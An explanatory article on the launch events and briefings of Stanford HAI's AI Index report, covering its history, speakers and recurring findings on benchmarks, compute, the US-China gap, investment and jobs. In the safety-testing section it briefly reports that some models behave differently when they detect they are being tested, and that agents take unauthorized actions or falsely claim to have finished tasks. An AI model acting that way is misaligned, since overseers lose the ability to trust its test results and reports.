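# The Launch Events and Briefings of Stanford's AI Index Report

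## What the AI Index is and how its launch events work

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence (AI) published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The team that produces the report is also called the AI Index. Each edition collects figures on AI research, model performance, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion, many of them from outside organizations. Each edition is named for the year it is published, so the 2026 edition mostly describes 2025.

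In recent years the people behind the Index have also presented each new edition in person. One of them gives a seminar at Stanford, which HAI usually records, and several travel to briefings elsewhere, most often in Washington. Many of the speakers belong to the steering committee, the group of academics and industry figures that guides each edition. A typical event lasts about an hour, including questions, and summarizes a report of several hundred pages.

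### Origins and growth

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that periodically assesses the field and its effects on society over a century. AI100 began in December 2014 and issued its first report in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Its third report did not come out until November 2026, so the reports are too infrequent to track the field from year to year.

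Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted regular data on artificial intelligence. He complained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial Intelligence". He recruited three colleagues to a steering committee: Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. They published the first report in 2017 and called it "a starting point for the conversation" in its launch notice, MIT IDE's *AI Experts Launch Data Index Report* (2017).

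It was short. Perrault, recalling it nine years later at a Washington event transcribed in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), thought it was about 60 pages. The second edition followed in December 2018, with Shoham as chair of a committee that had grown to nine. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) already listed Stanford's "Human-Centered AI Initiative" as the publisher in its suggested citation. The institute itself launched in early 2019, and the Index has been part of it since that year's edition.

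The AI Index published no edition in 2020, so the 2026 edition is the ninth, not the tenth. The list of past editions in AIhub's *2022 Artificial Intelligence Index Report published* (2022) goes from 2019 to 2021, and by then the Index had moved from a winter to a spring release.

The report grew quickly in length and then levelled off. The 2023 edition had more than 350 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *The state of artificial intelligence* (2023). The 2025 edition had 456, according to *The AI Race Accelerates* (2025), a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The 2026 edition is slightly shorter, at 423 pages, but has more specialized chapters. Science and medicine first got a shared chapter in 2024, and each now has its own. The other seven chapters of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) cover research and development, technical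 performance, responsible AI, the economy, education, policy and governance, and public opinion.

The committee has also grown, to 18 people, and still includes all four of its founders. Perrault told the Brookings audience that the team has always had two aims. It wants data series that run over many years, so that returning readers can see what has changed, and figures that are equally valid across the world. He said it mostly meets the first aim, apart from the occasional new topic for which it has a single data point. The second is harder. Comparing the amounts of research grants directly, for example, would be misleading because grants pay for different things in different places. A European grant may cover twelve months of a researcher's salary, while most of an American one goes to graduate students.

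### From data to release

Each edition of the AI Index starts with data from outside organizations. Seven supplied figures for 2026: Epoch AI (a research group that catalogues significant AI models), the code-hosting site GitHub, the jobs network LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, and the data firms Lightcast, Quid and Zeki. The list changes from year to year. *Inside New AI Index* (Maslej, 2024) named the International Federation of Robotics and Studyportals among the 2024 partners, but neither is on the 2026 list. Some suppliers also contribute to the report's chapters. The 2026 acknowledgements list McKinsey staff among the contributors to those on responsible AI and the economy.

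A small staff at Stanford then writes the report with committee members and outside researchers. They summarize it in highlights for each chapter and a list of top takeaways for the whole report, which had fifteen items in 2026. David Wessel, an economics specialist who moderated part of the Brookings event, praised these summaries and joked that ChatGPT must have helped with them. According to the report's front matter, human researchers wrote the text but did use ChatGPT and Claude to help refine and copy-edit drafts.

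HAI published the 2026 edition on Monday, 13 April, together with the underlying public data and images of the charts. On the same day it ran a news article, Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, which retold the findings as twelve takeaways. It also sent its subscribers an email that morning, and a copy survives because Cramer (2026), in *FW*, passed it on to a mailing list. The email advertised three events:

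- an online discussion that same morning, in which LinkedIn and the United Nations Development Programme hosted the lead researchers on the subject of work;
- a 90-minute event on 15 April at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank;
- a 75-minute seminar at Stanford on 20 May, which people could attend in person or online.

HAI later posted a recording of the Stanford session on its event page, Stanford HAI's *Inside the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

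Other years have followed much the same order, with the Washington event before the Stanford seminar. The Washington event has moved closer to publication, from nine days after release in 2021 to four in 2024, three in 2025 and two in 2026. The gap between release and the Stanford seminar has varied more. It was nine days in 2023, when HAI released the report on 3 April, the date of its article *2023 AI Index* (2023), and 37 days in 2026.

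Other meetings leave almost no public record. At Brookings, Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, said that he had come from briefings that morning and that Perrault and his co-chair had briefed other agencies during the same trip. He called the tour a "road show".

### Who presents it

The choice of speaker at Stanford has followed changes in who runs the Index. Jack Clark was co-chair of the steering committee when he gave the first two seminars, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark* (2021) and *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark on the 2022 AI Index Report* (2022). He shared the top position with Perrault in 2023, but by 2025 he was an ordinary member, as he was in 2026. Clark had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so for several years a founder of a leading AI company helped run a report that measures that company's products.

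Perrault, who gave the 2023 talk, Stanford HAI's *Ray Perrault* (2023), is the longest-serving of the regular speakers. He is a computer scientist at SRI, where from 2002 to 2009 he helped lead CALO, a project to build an office assistant that learns from its user. Apple's Siri grew partly out of CALO. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) calls him and Clark "co-directors", while HAI's page for the seminar that month called him co-chair of the steering committee. The two titles seem to refer to the same job. In 2026 the committee list has Perrault as chair and Yolanda Gil as co-chair, but both sign the introduction as co-chairs.

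Gil is a professor at the University of Southern California (USC) who has worked in AI for about four decades. She had replaced Clark alongside Perrault by the time Stanford HAI published its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), and in April 2026 she said she had worked with the Index for two years. She has not given the Stanford seminar alone, but she often speaks on panels elsewhere.

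In 2024, Nestor Maslej took over the seminar from the chairs. He was research manager and editor-in-chief for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, and he gave two seminars, Stanford HAI's *Presenting the 2024 AI Index* (2024) and *Presenting the 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). HAI's pages for both describe him as a research assistant. Sha Sajadieh, who had spent more than a decade in product management at technology companies, succeeded him as lead and editor-in-chief for 2026. Maslej stayed on as an affiliated researcher.

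The other regular participants are two HAI executives, Wald and Vanessa Parli. Stanford HAI's original listing for the April 2024 Washington launch, *2024 AI Index Report D.C. Launch* (2024), lists Wald, who spoke there, as deputy director and Parli as director of research. Wald, a former policy director of the institute, had become executive director by the time he presented the 2025 edition in New York. Parli is now managing director of programs and external engagement. Both were on the steering committee in 2026.

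### The events and what survives of them

The table lists the main public presentations since 2021 and one closed session, Stanford HAI's *AI in 2020* (2021). Only congressional staff could attend that session, and they needed a congressional email address to register. HAI held it with the AI caucuses of Congress, which are groups of legislators interested in AI. Later Washington launches have been broader. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, hosted the 2024 launch at its Washington office. Its invitation, Hoover Institution's *2024 AI Index Report D.C. Launch* (2024), listed a panel, a livestream and a reception. HAI's current page, Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report D.C. Launch* (2024), dates the event to 19 April. In 2025, Microsoft provided the room and LinkedIn, which it owns, was a co-host, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Index 2025 Report* (2025).

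The Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organization and think tank, held an evening meeting in New York and published it as *Artificial Intelligence in 2025* (2025). The exact date is uncertain, but Wald remarked that Wired, Politico, Fortune and Fox News had all covered the Index that week, which would fit a meeting soon after the release on 7 April. USC's Information Sciences Institute hosted a panel in July, which Lee (2025) described in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*.

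| Date | Host and place | Speakers | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | HAI and congressional AI caucuses | Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli, Terah Lyons, Michael Sellitto | Invitation from Stanford HAI |
| 31 March 2021 | Stanford | Jack Clark | Recording from Stanford HAI |
| 30 March 2022 | Stanford, online | Jack Clark | Recording from Stanford HAI |
| 12 April 2023 | Stanford | Ray Perrault | Recording from Stanford HAI |
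| 19 April 2024 | Hoover Institution, Washington | Erik Brynjolfsson, Russell Wald, Vanessa Parli, Rohini Kosoglu | Recording from Stanford HAI |
| 1 May 2024 | Stanford | Nestor Maslej | Event page from Stanford HAI; recording |
| 10 April 2025 | Microsoft and LinkedIn, Washington | HAI team and panel, names not given | Event page from Stanford HAI |
| 2025, day uncertain | Council on Foreign Relations, New York | Russell Wald, Yolanda Gil, James Landay, Sebastian Elbaum | Full transcript from the Council on Foreign Relations |
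| 30 April 2025 | Stanford | Nestor Maslej | Recording from Stanford HAI |
| 17 July 2025 | USC Information Sciences Institute, Marina del Rey | Ray Perrault, Yolanda Gil, Karl Jacob, Karina Montilla Edmonds | Written highlights by Lee |
| 15 April 2026 | Brookings Institution, Washington | Sha Sajadieh, Ray Perrault, Sharat Raghavan, Yolanda Gil, Elham Tabassi, Russell Wald | Full transcript from Brookings |
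| 20 May 2026 | Stanford | Sha Sajadieh | Recording from Stanford HAI |

There is no known Washington launch for 2023. It is also unclear whether the team publicly presented the first three editions, from 2017 to 2019. A third-party video listing, *stanford's ai index report 2024*, lists the recording of the 2024 seminar at 70 minutes.

Only two events have a full transcript. The Council's has bracketed corrections and reads cleanly, but Brookings' is an automated transcript with minimal review, and it turns "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) into "agent TKI". Speakers can also misdescribe a figure, which is another reason to check it against the report. Sajadieh told the Brookings audience that only 6% of teachers feel prepared to give guidance on AI tools, but in the written edition, 6% is the share of teachers who say that their school's AI policies are clear. Lee's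 highlights of the USC panel give selected answers in polished form and leave out the audience's questions.

There is little evidence about the size of the audience. Stanford HAI's *The 12 Most-Watched Videos of 2022* (2022) includes Clark's second talk but gives no view counts. Wright (2022) summarizes the same talk in *Jack Clark Presenting the 2022 AI Index Report*, on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website.

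### Two formats

The Stanford seminar has a single speaker, who has most of an hour to work through the chapters in turn. Clark's 2022 talk covered the highlights, added some high-level analysis and ended with audience questions. The early sessions lasted an hour, and since 2024 HAI has scheduled 75 minutes over lunchtime. The seminar is fairly informal, and in 2023 people could have breakfast with the speaker beforehand, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar| Ray Perrault* (2023).

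Briefings elsewhere usually pair a short talk with a panel, and the panel takes up most of the time. At Brookings, Elham Tabassi, who directs the think tank's AI initiative, gave a brief welcome. Sajadieh then went quickly through her slides, which covered adoption, investment, model performance, transparency, science, schools, jobs, regulation and public attitudes. Wessel, Perrault and LinkedIn's Sharat Raghavan then had fifteen minutes to discuss economic data and five for questions. Wessel collected three questions at once and, because time was short, told each of his two guests to pick one. In the last segment, the Brookings economist Sanjay Patnaik moderated a longer panel with Gil, Wald and Tabassi. He first asked what each of them found most significant in the report, then moved to the testing of AI systems, international governance and American pessimism about AI, and finally took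 questions.

Most of the panellists at these events help to make the Index, though the panels look like outside discussion of it. Everyone on the closing panel at Brookings sat on the steering committee, including Tabassi, and Raghavan's employer supplies some of the data. The event at the Council on Foreign Relations came closer to an outside view. Wald gave the slide talk, and then Vijay Vaitheeswaran, a journalist from The Economist, questioned Gil, HAI's co-director James Landay, and Sebastian Elbaum, the Council's own technologist in residence.

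Hosts also influence which parts of the report get attention. The Council's discussion opened with the rivalry between the United States and China. The 2025 launch at Microsoft, co-hosted by LinkedIn, had a panel on workers and firms. When Quid, the data supplier, hosted Maslej in May 2025, it included a live demonstration of its own product (programme for *A Deep Dive Into the 2025 Stanford AI Index Report*, Quid, 2025).

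The biggest difference between a panel and the printed edition is that panellists give opinions. Wald told the Brookings audience that the Index is mainly data, and that the event was "our opportunity as individuals to give contextual side to this". He then offered his own hypothesis about why Chinese models had caught up so fast. Gil said that only a few dozen people in the world can advance the leading models, after pointing out that the claim is not in the report. Speakers do not always separate their own views from the report's findings this clearly, so a remark from one of these panels counts as a finding of the Index only if it appears in the edition.

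## Recurring findings on capability, compute and the United States and China

Four findings about the technology come up at the launch events year after year. The benchmarks used to test models become too easy for them. The largest models take more and more computing power to train, while the price of using a model of a given quality falls. Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones. Developers disclose less about their best models, and outside testing of their safety remains weak.

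### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. It becomes saturated when the top models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Wright's summary, Clark said in a 2022 seminar that language systems had passed the human baseline on simpler tasks but were still below it on complex ones. The 2023 edition listed saturation among its main takeaways.

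By 2025 the cycle had become much faster. Wald told the Council on Foreign Relations about three benchmarks introduced in 2023. Within a year, top scores had risen by 18.8 percentage points on MMMU (questions that combine text and images), 48.9 on GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and 67.3 on SWE-bench (software engineering tasks). A year later, Sajadieh said at Brookings that some hard tests now last only months. In the 2026 edition, her team cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, on which the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

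One of the Index's charts compares models with people. For each benchmark, the team divides the year's best model score by the human score on the same tasks, so 105% means that a model scored 5% higher than people. These percentages are easy to mistake for the share of tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software benchmark, the 2026 chart shows the best model score rising from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two late-2025 models, which means they still failed almost a quarter of the tasks.

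The human baseline also depends on how much time people get. Landay warned the Council's audience about this when someone asked what happens once models pass that baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) describes an example from RE-Bench, a set of complex tasks for AI agents. The top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

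The 2026 edition also notes that some benchmark questions are faulty, giving error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks. The highest rate is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure is probably a mistake. It comes from Truong and colleagues, who developed a method for flagging suspicious questions for experts to check. The Index's chart labels the axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the top 50 flagged items that are actually faulty. The text also mentions precision of up to 84%, and 42 out of 50 is 84%. So the 42 is most likely a count of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ones, and the error rate for the whole benchmark remains unknown.

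### Compute and cost

Wald illustrated the rising cost of training with the Index's estimates for two models. The Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies today's language models, cost less than $700 to train. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, more than 250,000 times as much. The Transformer was a small research model and Gemini Ultra was one of the largest commercial systems of its time, so the comparison shows how expensive it has become to compete at the frontier.

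Training a model to a fixed standard has become cheaper. Clark said in 2022 that training an AI model could cost as little as $5. Maslej told VentureBeat in 2025 that training costs remained high but the cost of developing "high-quality—though not frontier—models is plummeting".

The cost of the largest models has risen mainly because they use more training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Wald said that training compute doubles every five months, which works out at about 5.3-fold growth a year. The data come from Epoch AI, which often has to estimate them because developers do not publish the numbers. Its researchers either work from the type of hardware and how long it ran, or count the arithmetic operations that a model of that design and dataset would need. If neither is possible, they infer compute from benchmark performance.

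Inference cost, the price of running a trained model to answer queries, has fallen. The Index team looked for the cheapest model that reached GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, the 280-fold drop that speakers often quote. HAI describes the period as about 18 months, but the dates are 23 months apart, so the price halved about every 2.8 months.

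Better hardware explains only a small part of this. Wald said hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which would roughly halve the price over the same period. Smaller models probably account for much more. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and by 2024 one with 3.8 billion could do it. Prices also fall at different rates for different tasks, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so the 280-fold figure is one example and not a general price index.

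The 2026 edition added an estimate of the world's total AI computing capacity. It put capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI infers this from chip companies' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. According to the edition, capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The chart shows the same growth between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 4.98 million to 16.54 million. Capacity then rises only slightly in the last quarter, which suggests that some data were missing and that 17.1 million is too low.

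This total covers all AI chips from the main designers, including those used to answer users' queries, so it does not measure training compute alone. The chapter's introduction nevertheless describes the 3.3-fold growth as growth in the computing power behind notable models. If individual training runs kept growing 5.3-fold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, the largest runs would use a growing share of the world's chips or last much longer, and one of the two rates would eventually have to change.

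### How far ahead the United States is

The Index's main evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models now comes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals their names. Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model to turn all the votes into a rating for each chatbot.

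These ratings work much like those of chess players. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. If the higher-rated model is ahead by D points, the expected share of votes for it is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a gap of 97 points, people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−97/400)) is about 0.64. With a gap of 25 points, the figure is about 54%, close to an even split.

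The table applies the formula to the gaps in the 2026 edition. The percentages in the third column are the Index's own.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap according to the Index | Expected preference for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top closed and open-weight models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Top four models, 2025 edition | about 97 | none given | 64% |
| Top US and Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
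| Top closed and open-weight models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |
| Top US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Top four models, March 2026 | under 25 | none given | at most 54% |

Sajadieh quoted the fall from 97 points to 25 just before she turned to China, but that finding is separate from the gap with China. In March 2026 the four companies within 25 points of each other were all American: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. The gap with China was larger, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, rated 1,464.

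The Index turns this 39-point gap into "2.7%" by dividing it by the lower rating, 1,464. This percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, and a text on chess ratings from the University at Buffalo calls such ratings "expressly relative". If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the percentage would rise to 8.4%, even though people's preferences had not changed.

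The rating scale has shifted over time. In December 2023 LMSYS rated an early version of GPT-4 at 1,201, while the 2026 edition lists what is evidently the same model at 1,322. The edition also has two percentages for the 49-point gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the result depends on the divisor. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower one gives 3.4%.

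Arena ratings have other weaknesses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which the Index cites, describes how companies privately tested models on the site and published only some of the scores. A company that tests many versions and releases the best one will tend to get an inflated rating, partly through luck. The paper also found that proprietary developers got more data from Arena than open-source developers did. Since many leading Chinese models are open-weight, this may have made the American lead look larger than it was.

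Arena also changes its methods. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 it began counting votes from a second type of comparison, in which two models take over a conversation a user has already started. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both biases and began adding such votes from as far back as March, so that month's ratings may no longer exactly match those in the 2026 edition.

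Other evidence also points to a narrow gap between American and Chinese models. HAI reported in 2025 that the difference on MMLU and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had fallen from double digits in 2023 to almost zero in 2024. This evidence is limited because models will look similar on any benchmark that most of them have nearly mastered.

The United States has a clearer lead in the number of notable models, those that Epoch AI lists as significant. The 2025 edition counted 40 from the United States and 15 from China for 2024, and the 2026 edition counted 59 and 35 for 2025. Both countries nevertheless released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024, according to the 2026 edition. Counts from different editions are not comparable because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database.

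At Brookings, Wald hypothesized that China had progressed because its developers had embraced open source and could build on each other's work. This may be part of the explanation, but the top Chinese model in March 2026 was not open-weight. The best open-weight model on Arena was GLM-5, also Chinese, with a rating 10 points lower. Elbaum told the Council's audience that open models also give China influence, even if its models are not the best, because companies abroad can build products on them.

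### Safety testing and disclosure

In 2025 Wald said that many developers test their models for safety, but often internally and without common standards, so outsiders cannot easily compare the results. He said that independent evaluators such as Gryphon, Apollo Research and METR assess only selected models, and that other researchers cannot widely validate their findings.

The 2026 edition similarly reports that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few consistently do so for safety, fairness and similar concerns. The Index team assumes that the scores companies report are accurate, although the same chapter notes that independent testers have sometimes found worse performance.

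Companies have also become more secretive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their data, compute, risks and policies, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to Lynch. Developers did not release the training code for 81 of 102 notable models from 2025, and made it open source for four. This secrecy weakens the AI Index's own data. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mainly because several leading companies no longer report them.

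More disclosure would not be enough, because researchers do not yet know how to measure these systems well. At Brookings, Gil compared AI with aviation and medical devices, where safety engineers have established methods for analyzing complex systems and detecting when they are entering a dangerous state. "We have nothing like that in AI," she said, and called for more investment in the science of measurement.

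Tabassi explained why AI agents make testing harder. With an ordinary chatbot, a tester can give one input, score one answer and repeat the experiment. An agent makes a series of decisions and uses other software, so the tester has to judge the whole sequence. Its actions also change its surroundings, so the same agent can start from the same point twice and end up with different results. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and finding the original error may require a full record of their actions. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

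Arena's experience since then supports her argument. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents based on how they behave in real use, and it had to redesign two of the measures within months. One scored how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, but it used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit. In October Arena introduced an index of agent reliability that covers unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

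### How the speakers' forecasts turned out

Wald made the most specific forecast, telling the Council in 2025 that if current trends continued, China would most likely have overtaken the United States by the next report. Instead, the American lead on Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. The 2026 edition does say that the two countries have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, but it is inconsistent about the main example. It variously describes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as matching the top American model, surpassing it or trailing it by 5 points.

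Elbaum's prediction at the same event was closer. He thought that the gap might not get much smaller, since following is easier than leading, and that the two countries would stay very close.

He was more doubtful about growth in computing power, which he thought was unsustainable because power plants take too long to build. He gave no date for the limit, and growth had not stopped by the end of 2025. The Index's estimate of AI data centers' power capacity more than doubled that year, from 13.5 to 29.6 gigawatts. The estimate multiplies the rated power of the chips sold by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment, so it does not measure how much electricity the centers used.

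Landay also expected progress to slow without new ideas. He said forgetting and hallucination (making things up) were fundamental to current designs, and that capabilities would not simply keep rising. A year later, Gil told the Brookings audience that she too had expected a plateau "at some point, and it's not happening". She found this remarkable because the leading companies were all still building on the Transformer design from 2017.

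The benchmark results support her, though the improvement on Arena is less dramatic. The top rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, which implies that people would prefer the newer model about 74% of the time. This probably understates the improvement, since voters can reward a better answer only when they can tell it is better.

Perrault expressed doubts about language models' reasoning in July 2025. According to Lee's highlights of the USC panel, he said that the models fail at problems that require applying rules systematically, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers, which a schoolchild can do with a pencil. He said models designed for reasoning did slightly better, but "they just break a little further along".

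This has not held up as a general claim about reasoning. The 2026 edition reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It scored 35 points, up from 28 for the previous year's silver-medal result, and worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit.

His multiplication example tests something narrower. Working out the answer by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications plus additions, and one slip makes the result wrong. An Olympiad problem depends much more on finding the right idea, so a model could be excellent at one and unreliable at the other. Perrault also mentioned the practical solution of letting the language model pass such calculations to conventional software. The 2026 edition describes such tool use as a basic ability for agents,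 and the best model scored 77.5% on the Berkeley benchmark that measures it.

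## Recurring findings on investment, work, regulation and public opinion

Each year, the launch events also cover investment in AI, how widely people use it, its effect on jobs, how governments respond and what the public thinks. The figures come mostly from commercial databases and surveys, so they depend heavily on what the supplier chose to count.

### Investment

The main series tracks private investment, which covers venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, using figures from Quid. In his 2022 seminar, Clark put the total for 2021 at $94 billion, according to Wright. Three years later, Wald told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States alone had attracted $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for China. In 2025 the American total rose to $285.9 billion and the Chinese total to $12.4 billion, so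 American investment went from about 12 times China's to about 23 times.

Investment figures from different editions are hard to compare. Clark's figure for worldwide private investment in 2021 was $94 billion, but the chart that Stanford HAI published in 2026 gives $145.4 billion for that year, probably because Quid has since revised its data or added companies. On the newer series, investment grew 2.4-fold to $344.7 billion in 2025, whereas comparing the 2025 total with Clark's figure would suggest 3.7-fold growth. The newer series also shows a fall to $104.3 billion in 2023, before investment more than doubled in 2025.

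The 2026 edition also gives a larger total of $581.7 billion for "corporate investment", which adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to private investment. Money spent on an acquisition mostly goes to the previous owners, so this total is a poor measure of new spending on AI. Even the private total depends on a few very large deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round equaled about 14% of American private investment in 2025.

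Wald warned the audience at Brookings that the comparison with China was not "apples to apples" because it leaves out public money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which seek both financial returns and progress on state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion in private investment that the Index records for China from 2013 to 2025. Adding the two would cut the American lead over that period from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times, but this calculation is rough because the periods differ, some deals may appear in both totals and American public money is still left out.

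Wald's 2025 talk did include some government commitments, such as a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund and a $100 billion Saudi initiative. These are announced programs that often last several years, so they cannot simply be added to a year's private investment. Research grants are also hard to compare because, as Perrault described, they pay for different things in different countries. He would rather know how many people in each country can develop new AI technology, because he thinks investment and publications mostly reflect that number. The Index has no uniform way to count these people, so he suggested publications as a partial substitute, since a researcher can write only so many papers a year.

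### Who uses AI

The adoption figure that speakers quote most often comes from McKinsey's annual survey. The share of respondents who said their organization used AI was 55% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. An organization needs to use AI in only one business function, such as marketing or IT, to be counted, so a company where one team writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

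Other answers in the survey show that much of this use is shallow. Just over half of respondents reported AI use in three or more functions. In nearly every function, fewer than 10% had reached large-scale use of AI agents, and in most functions a majority reported no use of agents. The results are self-reported, and a respondent at a large company may not know what colleagues elsewhere in the company are doing.

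Figures for the general population are harder to reconcile. Sajadieh said at Brookings that the United States leads in developing AI but ranks only 24th in using it, with 28.3% of the population doing so. Stanford HAI reports in the same takeaway that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years. The 53% comes from a survey of Americans, so the two numbers describe much the same population and differ because the data suppliers measured use differently.

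| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | McKinsey survey, 2025 | Respondents who say their organization uses AI in at least one function |
| 53% | Survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 | People who say they use generative AI |
| 56% | Estimate for US adults, early 2026 | Adults who use generative AI |
| 28.3% | Microsoft telemetry, second half of 2025 | Estimated share of the US population using AI, from automatically collected usage data |

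Of these methods, only Microsoft's can be used to rank countries. It puts AI use at 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. The low American rank may well be real, but the 28% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many Americans use AI, because surveys find about twice as many.

Sajadieh also told the audience that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got this number by asking people in online experiments how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average was $125, and multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives the total. The median was $11.40, so a minority of users who value the tools very highly account for most of the $172 billion.

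### Productivity and jobs

The 2025 events presented a fairly optimistic view of AI's effect on work. In its invitation to the Washington launch, Stanford HAI said that AI raises productivity, narrows the gap between low- and high-skilled workers and causes little fear of replacement. Gil told the Council on Foreign Relations that most people in the Index's survey data expected to keep their jobs over the next five years. Landay was more cautious. He compared AI with globalization, which made most Americans better off, though some steelworkers and autoworkers lost their jobs and their families' wealth.

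There is good evidence that AI narrows the skills gap between workers, at least within certain jobs. In one study cited by the Index, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced agents improved by 30% to 35%. In another, software developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and junior developers again gained the most.

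A year later, Brookings gave much more attention to young people who were not getting hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed payroll records and found that by September 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers continued to grow. This can happen even if AI helps junior staff most, because the productivity studies cover people who already have jobs, and an employer whose junior staff get more done may hire fewer of them.

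The 2026 edition measures the fall from 2024 in its list of takeaways but from the 2022 peak in its economy chapter. The starting date affects the explanation, because the pandemic hiring boom was ending by 2022 and ChatGPT did not appear until that November.

Perrault said that recent graduates were clearly finding it harder to get work, but that it was difficult to tell how much of this was due to AI. Some companies that blamed AI for layoffs may simply have hired too many people during the pandemic. They might also prefer to spend their money on hardware and data centers. In that case AI would still have contributed to the layoffs, but not by taking over the employees' work.

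Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from other causes by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed, and the gap widened from mid-2024. This comparison rules out general cutbacks at a firm, but it is less useful if firms had hired too many young programmers in particular.

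Other data are less alarming. Raghavan said that hiring on LinkedIn had followed a very similar pattern in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though he saw some weakness among copywriters and in early-career legal work. Many large technology firms had added software engineers in the previous year, and he suggested that cheaper software might increase demand for it. Stanford HAI also reports that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. These results count against a broad loss of jobs to AI so far, but they do not refute the payroll study, because a problem that mainly affects new graduates could easily go unnoticed in unemployment rates for all ages.

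### The study of experienced programmers

Perrault brought up a study in which highly experienced software engineers became less productive with AI. The automated transcript attributes it to "Meta", but he evidently meant the evaluator METR, because his description matches METR's 2025 study, which the 2026 edition discusses by name.

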